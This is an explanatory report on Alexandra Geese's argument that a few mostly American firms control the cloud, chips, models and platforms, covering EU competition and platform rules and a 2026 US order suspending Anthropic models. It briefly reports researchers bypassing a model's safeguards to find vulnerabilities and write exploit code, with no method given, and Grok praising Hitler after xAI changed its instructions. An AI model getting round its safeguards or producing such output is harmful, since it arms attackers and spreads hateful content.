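# Alexandra Geese on the concentration of power in big tech and AI firms

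## Who is Alexandra Geese, and what does she say a few companies control?

Alexandra Geese is a German Green politician who has sat in the European Parliament since 2019 and is the digital expert of its Greens/EFA group. She argues that a few companies, most of them American, control the cloud services, data, processing power and models that artificial intelligence depends on, and that this control gives them and the US government power over European democracy. Her case draws on two often separate debates, one about monopoly in digital markets and one about digital sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to run and govern its digital systems without depending on foreign companies or governments.

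Geese worked full-time as a conference interpreter until 2019, according to *Vitae*, the career page on her website. She joined Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence in 2020 and became her group's shadow rapporteur on the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2021, according to her author page at the Green European Journal. As shadow rapporteur, she negotiated the bill for her political group, while the rapporteur led for Parliament as a whole. Her European Parliament page lists her on the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy and on the delegation for relations with the United States. In February 2025 she became the Greens' coordinator on the new special committee on the European Democracy Shield, which dealt with foreign interference. Outside Parliament, she co-founded EuroStack, a proposal for linked European alternatives at every layer of digital technology, from chips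 to AI applications.

### What AI runs on

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model can predict text, recognise images or carry out tasks. The model learns from training data, such as web pages, books, pictures, recordings and records of what people do online. Training takes a great deal of compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Few developers own enough compute, so most rent it from the cloud, which is computing and storage that companies sell over the internet. The largest sellers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

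Each of these depends on the one beneath it. A developer without chips cannot train a model, however good its data. A business that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model must access it through an interface that the model's owner controls. When OpenAI changed the access points for its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly rebuilding, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), an address to a meeting at the European Parliament.

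There is also a loop from the top of the chain back to the bottom, described in *Competition in Generative AI* (2024), a submission to the European Commission by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. A better model attracts more users. Their payments fund more chips, and their feedback helps improve the model further. A European company that only adapts an American model gets little from this loop, because it cannot use its customers' feedback to improve the underlying model.

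Three EU laws regulate parts of this chain, but none of them determines who owns the data centres. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes competition duties on gatekeepers, the largest digital platforms, which the Commission designates because businesses depend on their services to reach customers. For example, it forbids gatekeepers to rank their own products above a rival's. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers platforms' responsibility for content, ranking systems and risks to society; the biggest platforms must assess those risks every year and reduce them. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets duties for others, such as software that screens job applicants.

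### Her diagnosis, layer by layer

Geese gives her fullest list of dependencies in the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's 2026 interview, *Digital sovereignty is not achieved by copying existing data-hungry and polarising platform models*. The foundation is affiliated with the German Greens. She says Europe relies on a small number of US "and, to some extent, Chinese" providers for cloud services, social networks, platforms, online services, app stores, AI models, and the supply chains for semiconductors and other hardware. She calls the whole chain a "stack". She says the DSA and DMA are the first effective rules against large platforms, but that the Commission lacks the will to enforce them. She also thinks enforcement would not be enough, since rules do not give Europe any capacity of its own.

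Geese's clearest example of how control of one layer gives a company power over another comes from *Europe Can't Defend Democracy on US Servers* (2025), her essay for Tech Policy Press. In 2021, Amazon's cloud business took the far-right social network Parler offline when it removed the network from its servers. Geese does not defend Parler, but she argues that a European network on American servers would be exposed in the same way.

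Geese told the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung that "AI technologies are controlled by US companies" in *3 Questions on the "AI Continent Action Plan" to Alexandra Geese MEP*, a 2025 interview about the Commission's plan for AI investment. She adds that language models carry values and ideologies, so a shift in the politics of the companies or of Washington will affect the models Europeans use. On data, she objects that AI tools harvest journalism while Google's dominance of advertising takes revenue from the publishers who produce it, and she considers Europe's industrial data a strength. She mentions chips but says little about them, though she concedes that no single European company can match the American or Chinese ones.

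Geese also argues in the essay that innovation usually comes from necessity, whereas today's AI applications are "largely the product of an excessive concentration of data and processing power". According to the Future of Life Institute's submission, industry produced 32 leading models in 2022 and universities produced three, which supports her claim as a description of who could build the models. Processing power explains more of that gap than hoarded data does. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, began without a search engine or a social network to supply them with personal data, but they needed the hyperscalers' money and machines. The other half of her claim, that concentration produced applications nobody much needed, is a judgement about their worth, and she offers no evidence for it in the essay.

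The AI risks she discusses follow from who owns the technology and what they use it for. In the 2025 interview she calls AI "a serious threat to our sustainability goals" because of the energy and water that data centres use. The American radio host Egberto Willies interviewed her in June 2026. His summary, *European MP Alexandra Geese* (2026), lists unpaid use of creators' work, lost jobs, energy and water use, and damage to democracy, in his words rather than hers. She does not discuss loss of control, the possibility that advanced AI systems escape human direction, in her essay or her two Böll interviews, so these sources don't show what she thinks about it.

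### What she argued before Trump's return

Geese held many of these views before Trump's second term. In a Green European Journal interview published in November 2021, she said that citizens' data should not go to "two or three global companies" and that a handful of firms controlled the market. She complained that American hyperscalers were supporting Gaia-X, a European cloud project, and that having to rely on Microsoft or Google "does not give us real strategic independence". She wanted digital research budgets to rise at least tenfold. She had concluded from Trump's first term that Europe could not simply keep depending on the United States.

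The danger she puts first has changed. In 2021 it was surveillance by American companies, which built profiles of users, and by the Chinese state, which used it to control its population. She warned that AI would extend both through biometric recognition and biased decisions. She called market concentration "the outcome of a lack of legislation", and the DSA and DMA were still drafts. By 2025 the laws existed, and she was describing an alliance between big tech companies and a US president who threatened tariffs if Europe enforced them. In her account, the companies' nationality had gone from a strategic weakness to a means of coercion.

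### Too few, and foreign

Geese usually claims both that too few firms hold power over digital markets and that these firms are foreign. Either could be true without the other, since a few European firms could dominate a market or many American firms could compete in it. Parliament's industry committee treated the two issues separately in its *Report on European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2025), where one recital deals with reliance on non-EU countries and the next with the concentrated power of a few technology companies. Geese objects to foreign suppliers whose government might use them against Europe, but not to all foreign suppliers. She names Canada, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan and India among possible partners for EuroStack.

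Figures for the cloud market support both claims. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70 percent of the European market, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, and their share fell from 29 percent to 15 percent. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2 percent each. *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (2025), a study for Parliament by Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte, puts the European share at 13 percent.

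Capital spending helps to explain why the gap does not close. US cloud providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, calls "an impossible hill to climb" for challengers. Brookings cites a McKinsey estimate that worldwide spending on AI data centres could pass $5 trillion by 2030. Still, European providers have held a share of about 15 percent in Europe since 2022, so they have lately been growing as fast as the market. The world market is an oligopoly, but its leaders also take business from one another. The same three companies have 63 percent of it, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*, but Amazon's share has slipped from a little over 32 percent in 2021 to just under 30, while Oracle and the "neoclouds", newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips, have gained slightly.

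The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the cloud market and less American. In March 2024 the Future of Life Institute put the US chip designer Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors used in AI at 90 percent. Many developers also write their training software in Nvidia's own system, which works only with its chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. IMD's *Digital sovereignty is not choosing Washington over Beijing* (2026) treats the Dutch ban on exports of ASML's most advanced machines to China as a sign of Europe's limited freedom, because Europe was applying a threshold it had not set. But the ban also shows that Europe owns one of the main bottlenecks in the supply chain. Europe's difficulty lies more in importing the finished product, $40 billion worth of American AI chips by IMD's figure, than in having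 nothing others need.

AI models themselves are where concentration falls furthest short of what Geese suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete closely for the lead, and only Google was already a giant in the platform era. Chinese developers release the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run on their own machines, and these are some months behind the leaders. Brookings reports research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models, which customers can reach only through the owner's service, took about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, although open ones were often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Brookings attributes this to lock-in, but part of the reason may be that customers pay for the best model available. The 80 percent figure also combines all closed suppliers, so it does not show that any one of them dominates.

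This supports her first claim more than her second. *How the EU became a digital colony*, in The Parliament Magazine, cites analysts who put the market share of Mistral, the leading French developer, at around 2 percent. If Europe chooses a Chinese model over an American one, it still has a foreign supplier, though a less dangerous one in this respect, because the developer cannot switch off a copy already running on a European server. The server still needs chips, and whoever adapts the model may have to rent them. According to the Future of Life Institute, every leading open model in 2024 relied on big tech companies' compute. Competition among models does not extend to chips and compute, where Geese's case is strongest.

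### Where the 80 percent comes from

Geese's essay supports its claim that the firms are foreign with a single figure, for which she gives no source. She writes that Europe will stay open to blackmail as long as 80 percent of its digital products and services "originate in the United States".

The most likely one is the industry committee's report. The committee adopted it in June 2025, four months before the essay, and Greens/EFA's *Quote from MEP Alexandra Geese* (2025) identifies her as the group's shadow rapporteur on it. According to the report, the EU relies on "non-EU countries", which include China, Taiwan and South Korea, for over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

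The figure was already in circulation. In its *Report on the state of the Digital Decade 2023* (2023), the European Commission wrote that the EU relies on "foreign countries" for more than 80 percent of digital products, "as well as for services, infrastructures, and intellectual property". The Commission does not footnote the number, and the example it gives next is semiconductors from Asia. The wording leaves unclear whether the 80 percent covers services. Others have since used the figure to mean different things. Schweizer, in *Why EU's dependency on foreign tech is risky* (2025), a report for the German broadcaster DW, describes it as the share of digital technologies that Europe imports from the United States and China together. IMD describes it as the share of Europe's digital economy that runs on non-EU infrastructure.

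A narrower version of Geese's claim would be well supported. Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues estimate that around 80 percent of European corporate spending on software and cloud services goes to US vendors. Their study appeared two months after her essay, so it cannot be her source. It also leaves out hardware, and researchers at the University of Bonn (2026) found an excessive dependence on China in the trade in digital goods. As a statement about all digital products and services, Geese's sentence is wrong or at least unsupported.

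Her second claim does not depend on the number, however. Euronews (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, even for the company's own foreign employees. European customers could turn to Anthropic's strong competitors, but the closest ones are also American and subject to the same government.

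## Why does she think this concentration endangers democracy?

Geese describes four ways the companies' power leads to political harm. The companies choose what citizens see on their platforms, and their AI models reflect their values. Europe's dependence on their services exposes it to pressure from the companies or Washington. They also gather wealth while young people lose jobs and, in her view, turn to the far right. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others, and several would exist even if the markets were less concentrated.

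### Control of attention

Most large social networks use engagement-based ranking, in which software orders each user's feed by what it predicts will hold attention or provoke a reaction. A post that makes people angry tends to collect comments and shares, so the software shows it to more people, who react in turn. Geese argues that this pushes down everything else, including the work of media that follow journalistic standards. Because attention is limited, she calls this a restriction on freedom of expression, even though no posts are deleted. She wants the Commission to ban engagement-based ranking.

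That stretches the term, since freedom of expression does not usually include a right to an audience, and every way of ordering a feed favours somebody. Her point about who chooses the order is stronger. She told the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung that a handful of platforms "decide whose views are seen and whose are suppressed", which gives foreign governments a way to influence opinion in the EU. She ties this to the US National Security Strategy of late 2025, which she reads as a plan to support "patriotic" parties such as Germany's far-right AfD. The strategy welcomes the growing influence of such parties, though it names none. In a newsletter that December, Geese went further and wrote that the United States was calling for the abolition of the EU, but the strategy does not call for that.

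Her main example is Romania, where Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, came first in the opening round of the presidential election in November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, after the president had declassified intelligence documents describing payments to influencers and some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became active shortly before the vote. Geese writes of "thousands of influencers paid" to promote Georgescu, which seems to conflate the accounts with the influencers. The Romanian outlet Snoop later reported that the National Liberals, a mainstream party, had paid for part of the influencer campaign, which ended up helping Georgescu. There is good evidence of a coordinated and undisclosed campaign, but less evidence of who directed all of it, and none that settles how many votes it changed.

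Before the repeat election in May 2025, the campaign group Global Witness tested TikTok's recommendations using new accounts that showed balanced political interests. Geese reports that TikTok showed these accounts almost three times as much far-right content as all other political content. Because the accounts were new, users' past activity cannot explain the imbalance. But if far-right supporters post more videos, or more popular ones, even a politically neutral ranking system would recommend more of them. The test also did not measure whether the posts persuaded anyone. The centrist Nicușor Dan won the election with about 54 percent of the vote, though he might have won by more if TikTok had recommended different posts.

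The best evidence against this part of Geese's argument comes from an experiment that Guess and colleagues report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). They gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not measurably change. Three months is short, and the experiment could not show what would happen if a whole country changed its feeds at once. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that polarising feeds make voters more polarised.

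It is also unclear whether concentration causes the problem. TikTok, created by a Chinese company, took users from the American incumbents with a particularly effective ranking system. Ten competing networks funded by advertising would have the same reason to hold people's attention. Concentration does matter when an owner intervenes manually, as Geese says Elon Musk has done on X to favour or limit certain accounts. Users and politicians who object have few other places to reach the same audience.

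### Values inside the models

The second danger Geese sees comes from language models, which she says carry values and would pass on any political shift among their makers. She told the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung that she fears a shift towards the authoritarian tendencies she sees in the US administration and parts of Silicon Valley.

Values can enter a model at several points. Developers select the text it learns from, then train it further by rewarding some answers over others. They can also add standing instructions that users do not see. New training data takes months to have an effect, but a developer can change the instructions in minutes. In July 2025, Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI withdrew the instruction. Governments can also apply pressure. That same month, Trump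 ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

Research supports the first half of her claim. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, which first appeared in 2024, Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe thousands of political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. The ratings differed between Western and Chinese models and with the language of the question. They also differed among American models, so models from the same country do not necessarily share an ideology.

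The second half, that a political turn among the makers will reach users, has less support. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left, including xAI's, even after the heads of several leading technology companies had moved closer to Trump. Americans' perceptions are an imperfect measure of slant, since an answer that looks left-wing in Texas may look ordinary in Denmark. But the result suggests that a model's politics do not simply match its owner's. Grok shows that an owner can push a model in a chosen direction, though the result may be crude enough for everyone to notice. A slower, subtler change would be harder to detect and would worry Geese more.

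Competition offers more protection with AI models than with social networks. A user who dislikes one chatbot can try another without leaving friends or followers behind. A European company can also keep using a downloaded open-weight model unchanged, even if its developer's views later change.

### Coercion through dependence

The third way Geese thinks concentration endangers democracy is through the threat of being cut off. Her first example is Amazon's removal of Parler from its cloud service, a private decision made after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Amazon said that Parler had failed to deal with posts that encouraged violence. A federal judge refused to make Amazon restore the service, and Parler returned about a month later with another host. The case shows that a cloud provider can take a network offline overnight, but also that a fairly simple service can move.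 A network built around one provider's databases and AI tools would be harder to move.

Her second example involves the United States government, which imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025 after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Geese points out that this came only weeks after Microsoft had promised to go to court to protect European data. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the International Criminal Court, but the company acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is unclear who made the decision, but this does not much weaken Geese's argument, because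 Khan lost the account as a result of American sanctions either way.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic cut off far more people. On 9 June the company had released two versions of the same model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter conveying the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

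The suspension lasted almost three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had limited an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to roughly 200 organisations. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of these, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access throughout. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among those that lost it.

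The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same, and trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but its account explains why the order came and why it ended.

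Many Europeans saw the ban as a weapon. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, described it as the first time Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects that reading in *The Anthropic episode*. It argues that officials probably used export controls because no other legal tool was available, and that the models were as unavailable in the United States as in France. By contrast, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argues in *US Access Ban on Anthropic’s Fable/Mythos 5* that the ban was more a geopolitical signal than a necessary security measure, since every leading model is vulnerable to a similar bypass.

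The IAPP has the better case on intent, because the June order did not single out Europe and ended once Anthropic had dealt with the technique. But Geese's argument requires only that Washington can cut Europeans off without asking them, whatever its intent. The order showed that Washington can do this within hours, and that American organisations may regain access first.

The order does not show that concentration was to blame. The government's power came from jurisdiction, and it could have sent the same letter to twenty American developers. Concentration affects how bad the loss is, because it determines how many good substitutes remain. In June 2026 there were several, so the disruption was limited. An order covering a hyperscaler's whole cloud would be more disruptive, because hospitals and ministries cannot move their systems quickly.

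Geese herself seems to have said little about the episode, but others made her argument. The newsletters on her English site from 28 June, 30 June and 9 July are about data centres, covert filming and Instagram. MLex (2026) reported that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said technological dependencies "can quickly become strategic vulnerabilities" and that economic, technological and informational power was gathering "in the very same few hands". Sergey Lagodinsky, a vice-chair of Geese's parliamentary group, warned in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that Europe was becoming a digital colony between two AI empires. On 14 July, members of the European Parliament's internal market committee questioned an Anthropic employee about Europe's reliance on American models, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

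### Jobs, wealth and the far right

The fourth route is economic. In her newsletter *The AI Lie on Labour Day* (2026), Geese writes that "AI bosses" take young people's jobs, pay hardly any taxes and accumulate wealth that workers once received as wages. Young people see that they will not live as well as their parents did, she writes, and this "drives many people into the arms of the far-right".

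Her German figures come from the German Economic Institute in Cologne. IT vacancies fell by 26.2 percent between 2023 and 2024, compared with 4.4 percent in all other occupations. Vacancies for computer science specialists with a master's degree or equivalent fell by 46.2 percent. She adds that more than 61,000 IT professionals were registered as unemployed in February 2026, nearly 23 percent more than a year earlier.

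These numbers don't establish a cause. The German economy shrank in both 2023 and 2024, and technology companies everywhere were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The comparison with other occupations shows that IT had a problem of its own, but not that AI caused it. The steep fall in vacancies doesn't fit her explanation well, because it came before AI systems could do long programming tasks on their own. The rise in unemployment by early 2026 fits better.

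The American figures are stronger evidence. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab analysed payroll records covering millions of workers. In occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer support, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of people aged 30 and over in the same fields grew by between 6 and 13 percent. A general slump would not easily produce that pattern. Young workers in exposed jobs still did worse after the researchers allowed for shocks that hit a whole company, such as a lost contract. AI is therefore a plausible cause, but not a proven one. Employers may have stopped hiring beginners for other reasons, and the decline started when few companies were using the technology seriously. The decline also seems to have come from employers hiring fewer newcomers, rather than from "AI bosses" taking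 jobs from people who had them.

The last step, from lost jobs to far-right votes, is the weakest. Geese cites no study of how unemployed graduates vote. In Germany's federal election of February 2025, the Left came first among the youngest voters and the AfD second. Economic frustration may well have contributed to both results. She also gives no figures in the post for the companies' taxes.

Inequality was also a theme of her interview with Willies. In his paraphrase, Geese argues that a local newspaper may know a technology giant has copied its reporting and still be unable to afford the lawsuit, and that European elites admire Silicon Valley's campuses without meeting Americans who work several jobs. Phrases on his page such as "theft at scale" and "Markets reward the predator" are his own commentary, not quotations from her.

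### "More fragile than it appears"

*Resistance to AI data centres is mounting in the US* (2026) describes a trip Geese took to the United States with eight other MEPs in May 2026, organised by the German Marshall Fund. In Prince William County, Virginia, the group toured a data centre with five units of 70 megawatts each and 76 diesel generators. Its operators consider it fairly small. Their presentation listed "anti-data centre activists" second among the threats they faced, after cyberattacks. Geese then met one such activist, Louise Schlossberg, a school social worker who has voted for both parties. Schlossberg told her that she could smell generator exhaust in her bedroom from miles away.

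Geese connects the visit to her argument about wealth. Data centres raise demand for electricity, which raises the price for every household on the grid. A representative of the US Conference of Mayors spoke of increases of 200 percent in the worst-affected areas. In Geese's view, ordinary families are paying part of the energy bill of five corporations that belong to the richest men in the world. But voters had recently removed the entire county council, which had approved more data centres. She concludes from this that big tech's power is "more fragile than it appears at first glance".

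One county is slim evidence for that, and her own account gives a reason to doubt it. She says the grid is so overloaded that new data centres can no longer connect to it, but companies that install their own gas turbines may keep building. Local opposition can delay a data centre, make it more expensive or push it into the next county, but it does not give the company's customers another supplier.

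The economist Cecilia Rikap gives a different explanation of where the power lies in Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026). She says that far-right technology bosses such as Musk "shout very loudly" and can distract people from the roots of corporate power, though she does not say that attention to them is irrelevant. She traces the power of the largest companies mainly to their control of knowledge and data, much of which others helped to produce. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for example, carry out around 90 percent of their research jointly with outside organisations. A company like Nvidia controls one market on which others depend, while these three control several and also have a wide view of what everyone else is doing through the cloud. Rikap compares the cloud to a supermarket where customers rent software, data and models without getting access to the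 code.

The objection applies to part of Geese's case. In her Labour Day post, she first attacks Musk and Google's founders, and her warnings about values and elections depend heavily on the alliance between technology bosses and Trump. If that alliance ended, those warnings would be much weaker, but the cloud market would not change. Her examples of coercion fit Rikap's view better because they involve Amazon and Microsoft, which didn't need far-right owners to have that kind of power over a customer. Personalities matter more on social networks, where an owner like Musk can change what millions of people see without asking anyone.

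## What does she want from competition law and digital regulation?

Geese thinks that Europe already has most of the laws it needs and that the Commission is too timid to use them. She wants the Commission to break up Google's advertising business, apply the Digital Markets Act strictly and use the Digital Services Act to end engagement-based ranking. She also opposes the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and AI rules that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and presented as simplification.

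The Commission did enforce the DMA against Google in 2026. Its decision of 23 July, *Alphabet* (European Commission, 2026), found that Google ranks its own shopping, flight, train and hotel services above competitors'. Google must also share search data with rivals, including AI chatbots, every day for five years at cost-based prices. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that Google failed to get most of the rarer searches removed from that data. Small competitors lack data on rare searches most, so the order may help new AI companies more than any fine would.

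However, the fine was only €460 million, or 0.13 percent of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, for a breach that had lasted 28 months, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). The DMA allows fines of up to 10 percent. Geese has a good case that the Commission acts slowly and imposes small fines, but she is wrong if she means that it won't act at all.

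### The Google advertising case

When someone opens a newspaper's website, an auction held just before the page loads usually decides which banner ads they see. The newspaper offers the space through a publisher ad server. Advertisers bid through buying tools, and an exchange picks the winner and takes a fee. Google has a product at every step: DoubleClick for Publishers is an ad server, Google Ads and DV360 are buying tools, and AdX is an exchange.

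The case centres on Google's conflict of interest. Google works for both the newspaper, which wants a high price, and the advertiser, which wants a low one. It also earns a fee on sales through its own exchange, AdX, so it gains from using AdX even when another exchange would serve its customers better.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* (2025) describes two ways Google exploited this position from at least 2014. First, its ad server gave AdX the value of the best competing bid in advance. Suppose a rival exchange offers €2.00 and an advertiser on AdX would pay €2.50. If AdX knows the rival's bid, it can win with €2.01, when it might otherwise have to offer close to €2.50, and the newspaper loses most of the difference. Second, Google Ads placed its bids mainly on AdX, which kept advertisers' money away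 from other exchanges. The full decision adds that DV360 lowered the bids it sent to rivals, according to Digiday's *The EC further pushes to rein-in Google’s ad tech monopoly*.

In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, ordered it to stop favouring its own services and gave it 60 days to propose a way of ending the conflict of interest. The Commission's preliminary view was that only selling part of the business would end the conflict. Geese welcomed the fine as a first step towards ending Google's "monopoly on power and data" in advertising, according to heise's *EU Commission imposes 2.95 billion euro fine on Google*. The fine equals only about ten days of Google's total EU revenue, which campaigners estimate at €288 million a day in Balanced Economy Project's *On the Brink-ema of the Break Up*.

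A month later Geese wrote that structural measures were "the only way for companies like Google to comply with the law". Such measures order a company to sell or separate part of its business, rather than pay a fine or follow a rule of conduct. She doesn't explain why nothing else would work, but others who want a sale do. They argue that a company with both the motive and the means to favour itself can replace a banned practice with a new one, and that regulators then have to supervise millions of auctions they cannot easily see into. The Balanced Economy Project points to precedents for separation, such as the American government's break-up of the telephone company AT&T in 1984.

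Google rejects the whole case. *The European Commission announcement about our advertising technology* (Taylor, 2023), a company post with later updates, argues that serving both advertisers and publishers makes advertising more efficient and that many competitors do the same. It says the average large publisher uses six platforms to sell ads, but that doesn't answer the charge that Google rigged the choice between them. Google's practical objections to a sale are better. AdX and the ad server also handle video and app advertising, where no court had found that Google held illegal power, and 92 percent of publishers get the ad server free, as Google's lawyers told the American court, according to Digiday. A new owner might start charging them.

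Google is appealing the Commission's decision. In November 2025 it filed a compliance plan under which it would change how its tools work but not sell any of them. The Commission gave itself more time in March 2026 and was still assessing the plan in September.

By then the American judge Leonie Brinkema had refused to order a sale. She had found in 2025 that Google illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, but in her remedies decision of 2 September 2026 she called a break-up "neither realistic nor needed", according to *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026). Instead, Google must connect its tools to Prebid, software that lets publishers offer their ad space to many exchanges at once. It must drop a rule that stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for rival exchanges, and it may not bring back its advance look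 at competing bids. Publishers can also take their data to another ad server.

The ruling left the Commission as the only regulator still arguing for a sale, according to The Next Web's *Brussels said only a breakup would fix Google’s ad tech*, and the Commission's tone has softened. Anthony Whelan, who heads its competition department, called structural remedies "of course very difficult". Google's tools form one global system, and several people behind the original complaint said privately that they no longer saw a way to sell the European part alone. Some members of the European Parliament want to keep the option of a breakup open, according to PYMNTS's *EU Lawmakers Press Brussels to Keep Breakup Option Open* (2026).

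Brinkema dismissed the claim that Google monopolised a market for advertisers' tools, whereas the Commission found Google dominant in both buying tools and publisher ad servers. The Commission therefore has a firmer basis than Brinkema had for objecting to one company representing both sides. But EU law allows a structural remedy only if no rule of conduct would work equally well, or if such a rule would burden the company more. The American remedies will now provide evidence on whether conduct rules work well enough. Geese's "only way" will look wrong if rival exchanges win business under those remedies, but Geese's case will be much stronger than it is today if Google finds ways round them.

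### From banner ads to AI models

Geese also wants to change the advertising market so that more of its revenue stays in Europe. She told the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung in 2025 that European advertisers' money goes mainly to Google and Meta and finances much of their AI development. She argues that with more competition, publishers would earn more, and money that now pays for American AI could be invested in European technology.

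Advertising is the main business of both Google and Meta, and its profits let them build data centres and train models without waiting for AI to pay for itself. But the case against Google doesn't involve Meta, and it concerns only a small part of Google's advertising money. In 2024 ads on other companies' sites and apps brought Alphabet about $30 billion out of revenue of $350 billion, and it passed much of that on to publishers. Most of the rest came from ads on its own services, chiefly search and YouTube, which a sale of AdX wouldn't affect.

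It is also unclear whether the money would reach European AI, even if a sale helped the press a lot. An American company could buy AdX, and a newspaper with more revenue would probably hire journalists before it invested in chips. A sale may have a larger effect through data, since owning every side of the auction lets Google see much of what happens across the market, but Geese's argument in the interview is about money.

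### Can the DMA reach cloud and AI?

Cloud computing has been on the DMA's fixed list of covered services from the start, but for years the Commission designated no cloud provider as a gatekeeper. The law's automatic thresholds are based partly on monthly user numbers, a measure that suits social networks better than services that companies buy for their own systems. The Commission can still designate a provider below the thresholds after a market investigation, and it opened investigations into Amazon and Microsoft in November 2025.

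Generative AI is harder to cover because the DMA doesn't list it as a separate category. A chatbot might count as a virtual assistant or as part of a search engine, but a company that only sells access to a model may fall outside the law. In April 2026 Parliament adopted a resolution urging the Commission to apply the DMA to cloud and AI. The Commission concluded in its review that the law needed no revision, so for now it has to use the existing categories.

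On 25 June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be designated as gatekeepers, as EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026) reported. Among its reasons, according to 钛媒体's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人*, a Chinese news report, were that customers face high switching costs and that AI tools have become decisive when companies choose a cloud. Much of the new demand for AI therefore stays with the providers that customers already use. This is close to Geese's argument that control of one layer brings power over the next.

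The Commission made the designations final on 8 December 2026, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. Geese had called for strong DMA enforcement in general terms the year before, but none of her newsletters in the three weeks after the June finding was about it.

Gatekeepers must, among other things, let customers move their data, and they must not use business customers' non-public data to compete with them. These duties could make it easier for a European company to leave Amazon, though the company would still need another provider to move to. The duties would help much less with the threat of being cut off, since Amazon would still be under American jurisdiction.

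### Changing the feeds

Geese's main demand under the DSA is a ban on ranking posts by engagement. She wants the Commission to assess the risks to elections, media freedom and public debate under Article 34 and then impose the ban under Article 35. Users would instead state what they want to see and could choose between ranking systems. She would also forbid platform owners to manually boost or limit particular accounts.

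By this standard, the Commission's first DSA fine disappointed her. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for a misleading blue checkmark, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. Geese called the fine "an important start, but not a breakthrough" in her press release that day, *€120 Million Fine for X Sends a Political Signal* (Geese, 2025), because the Commission had not ruled on X's algorithms. She wanted daily penalty payments, tough deadlines and, if necessary, direct intervention in the recommendation system. A day later, she wrote in *Europe Fined X, But It's Still Avoiding the Real Threat to Democracy* (Geese, 2025) that the Commission was avoiding the question of who regulates political reach in Europe.

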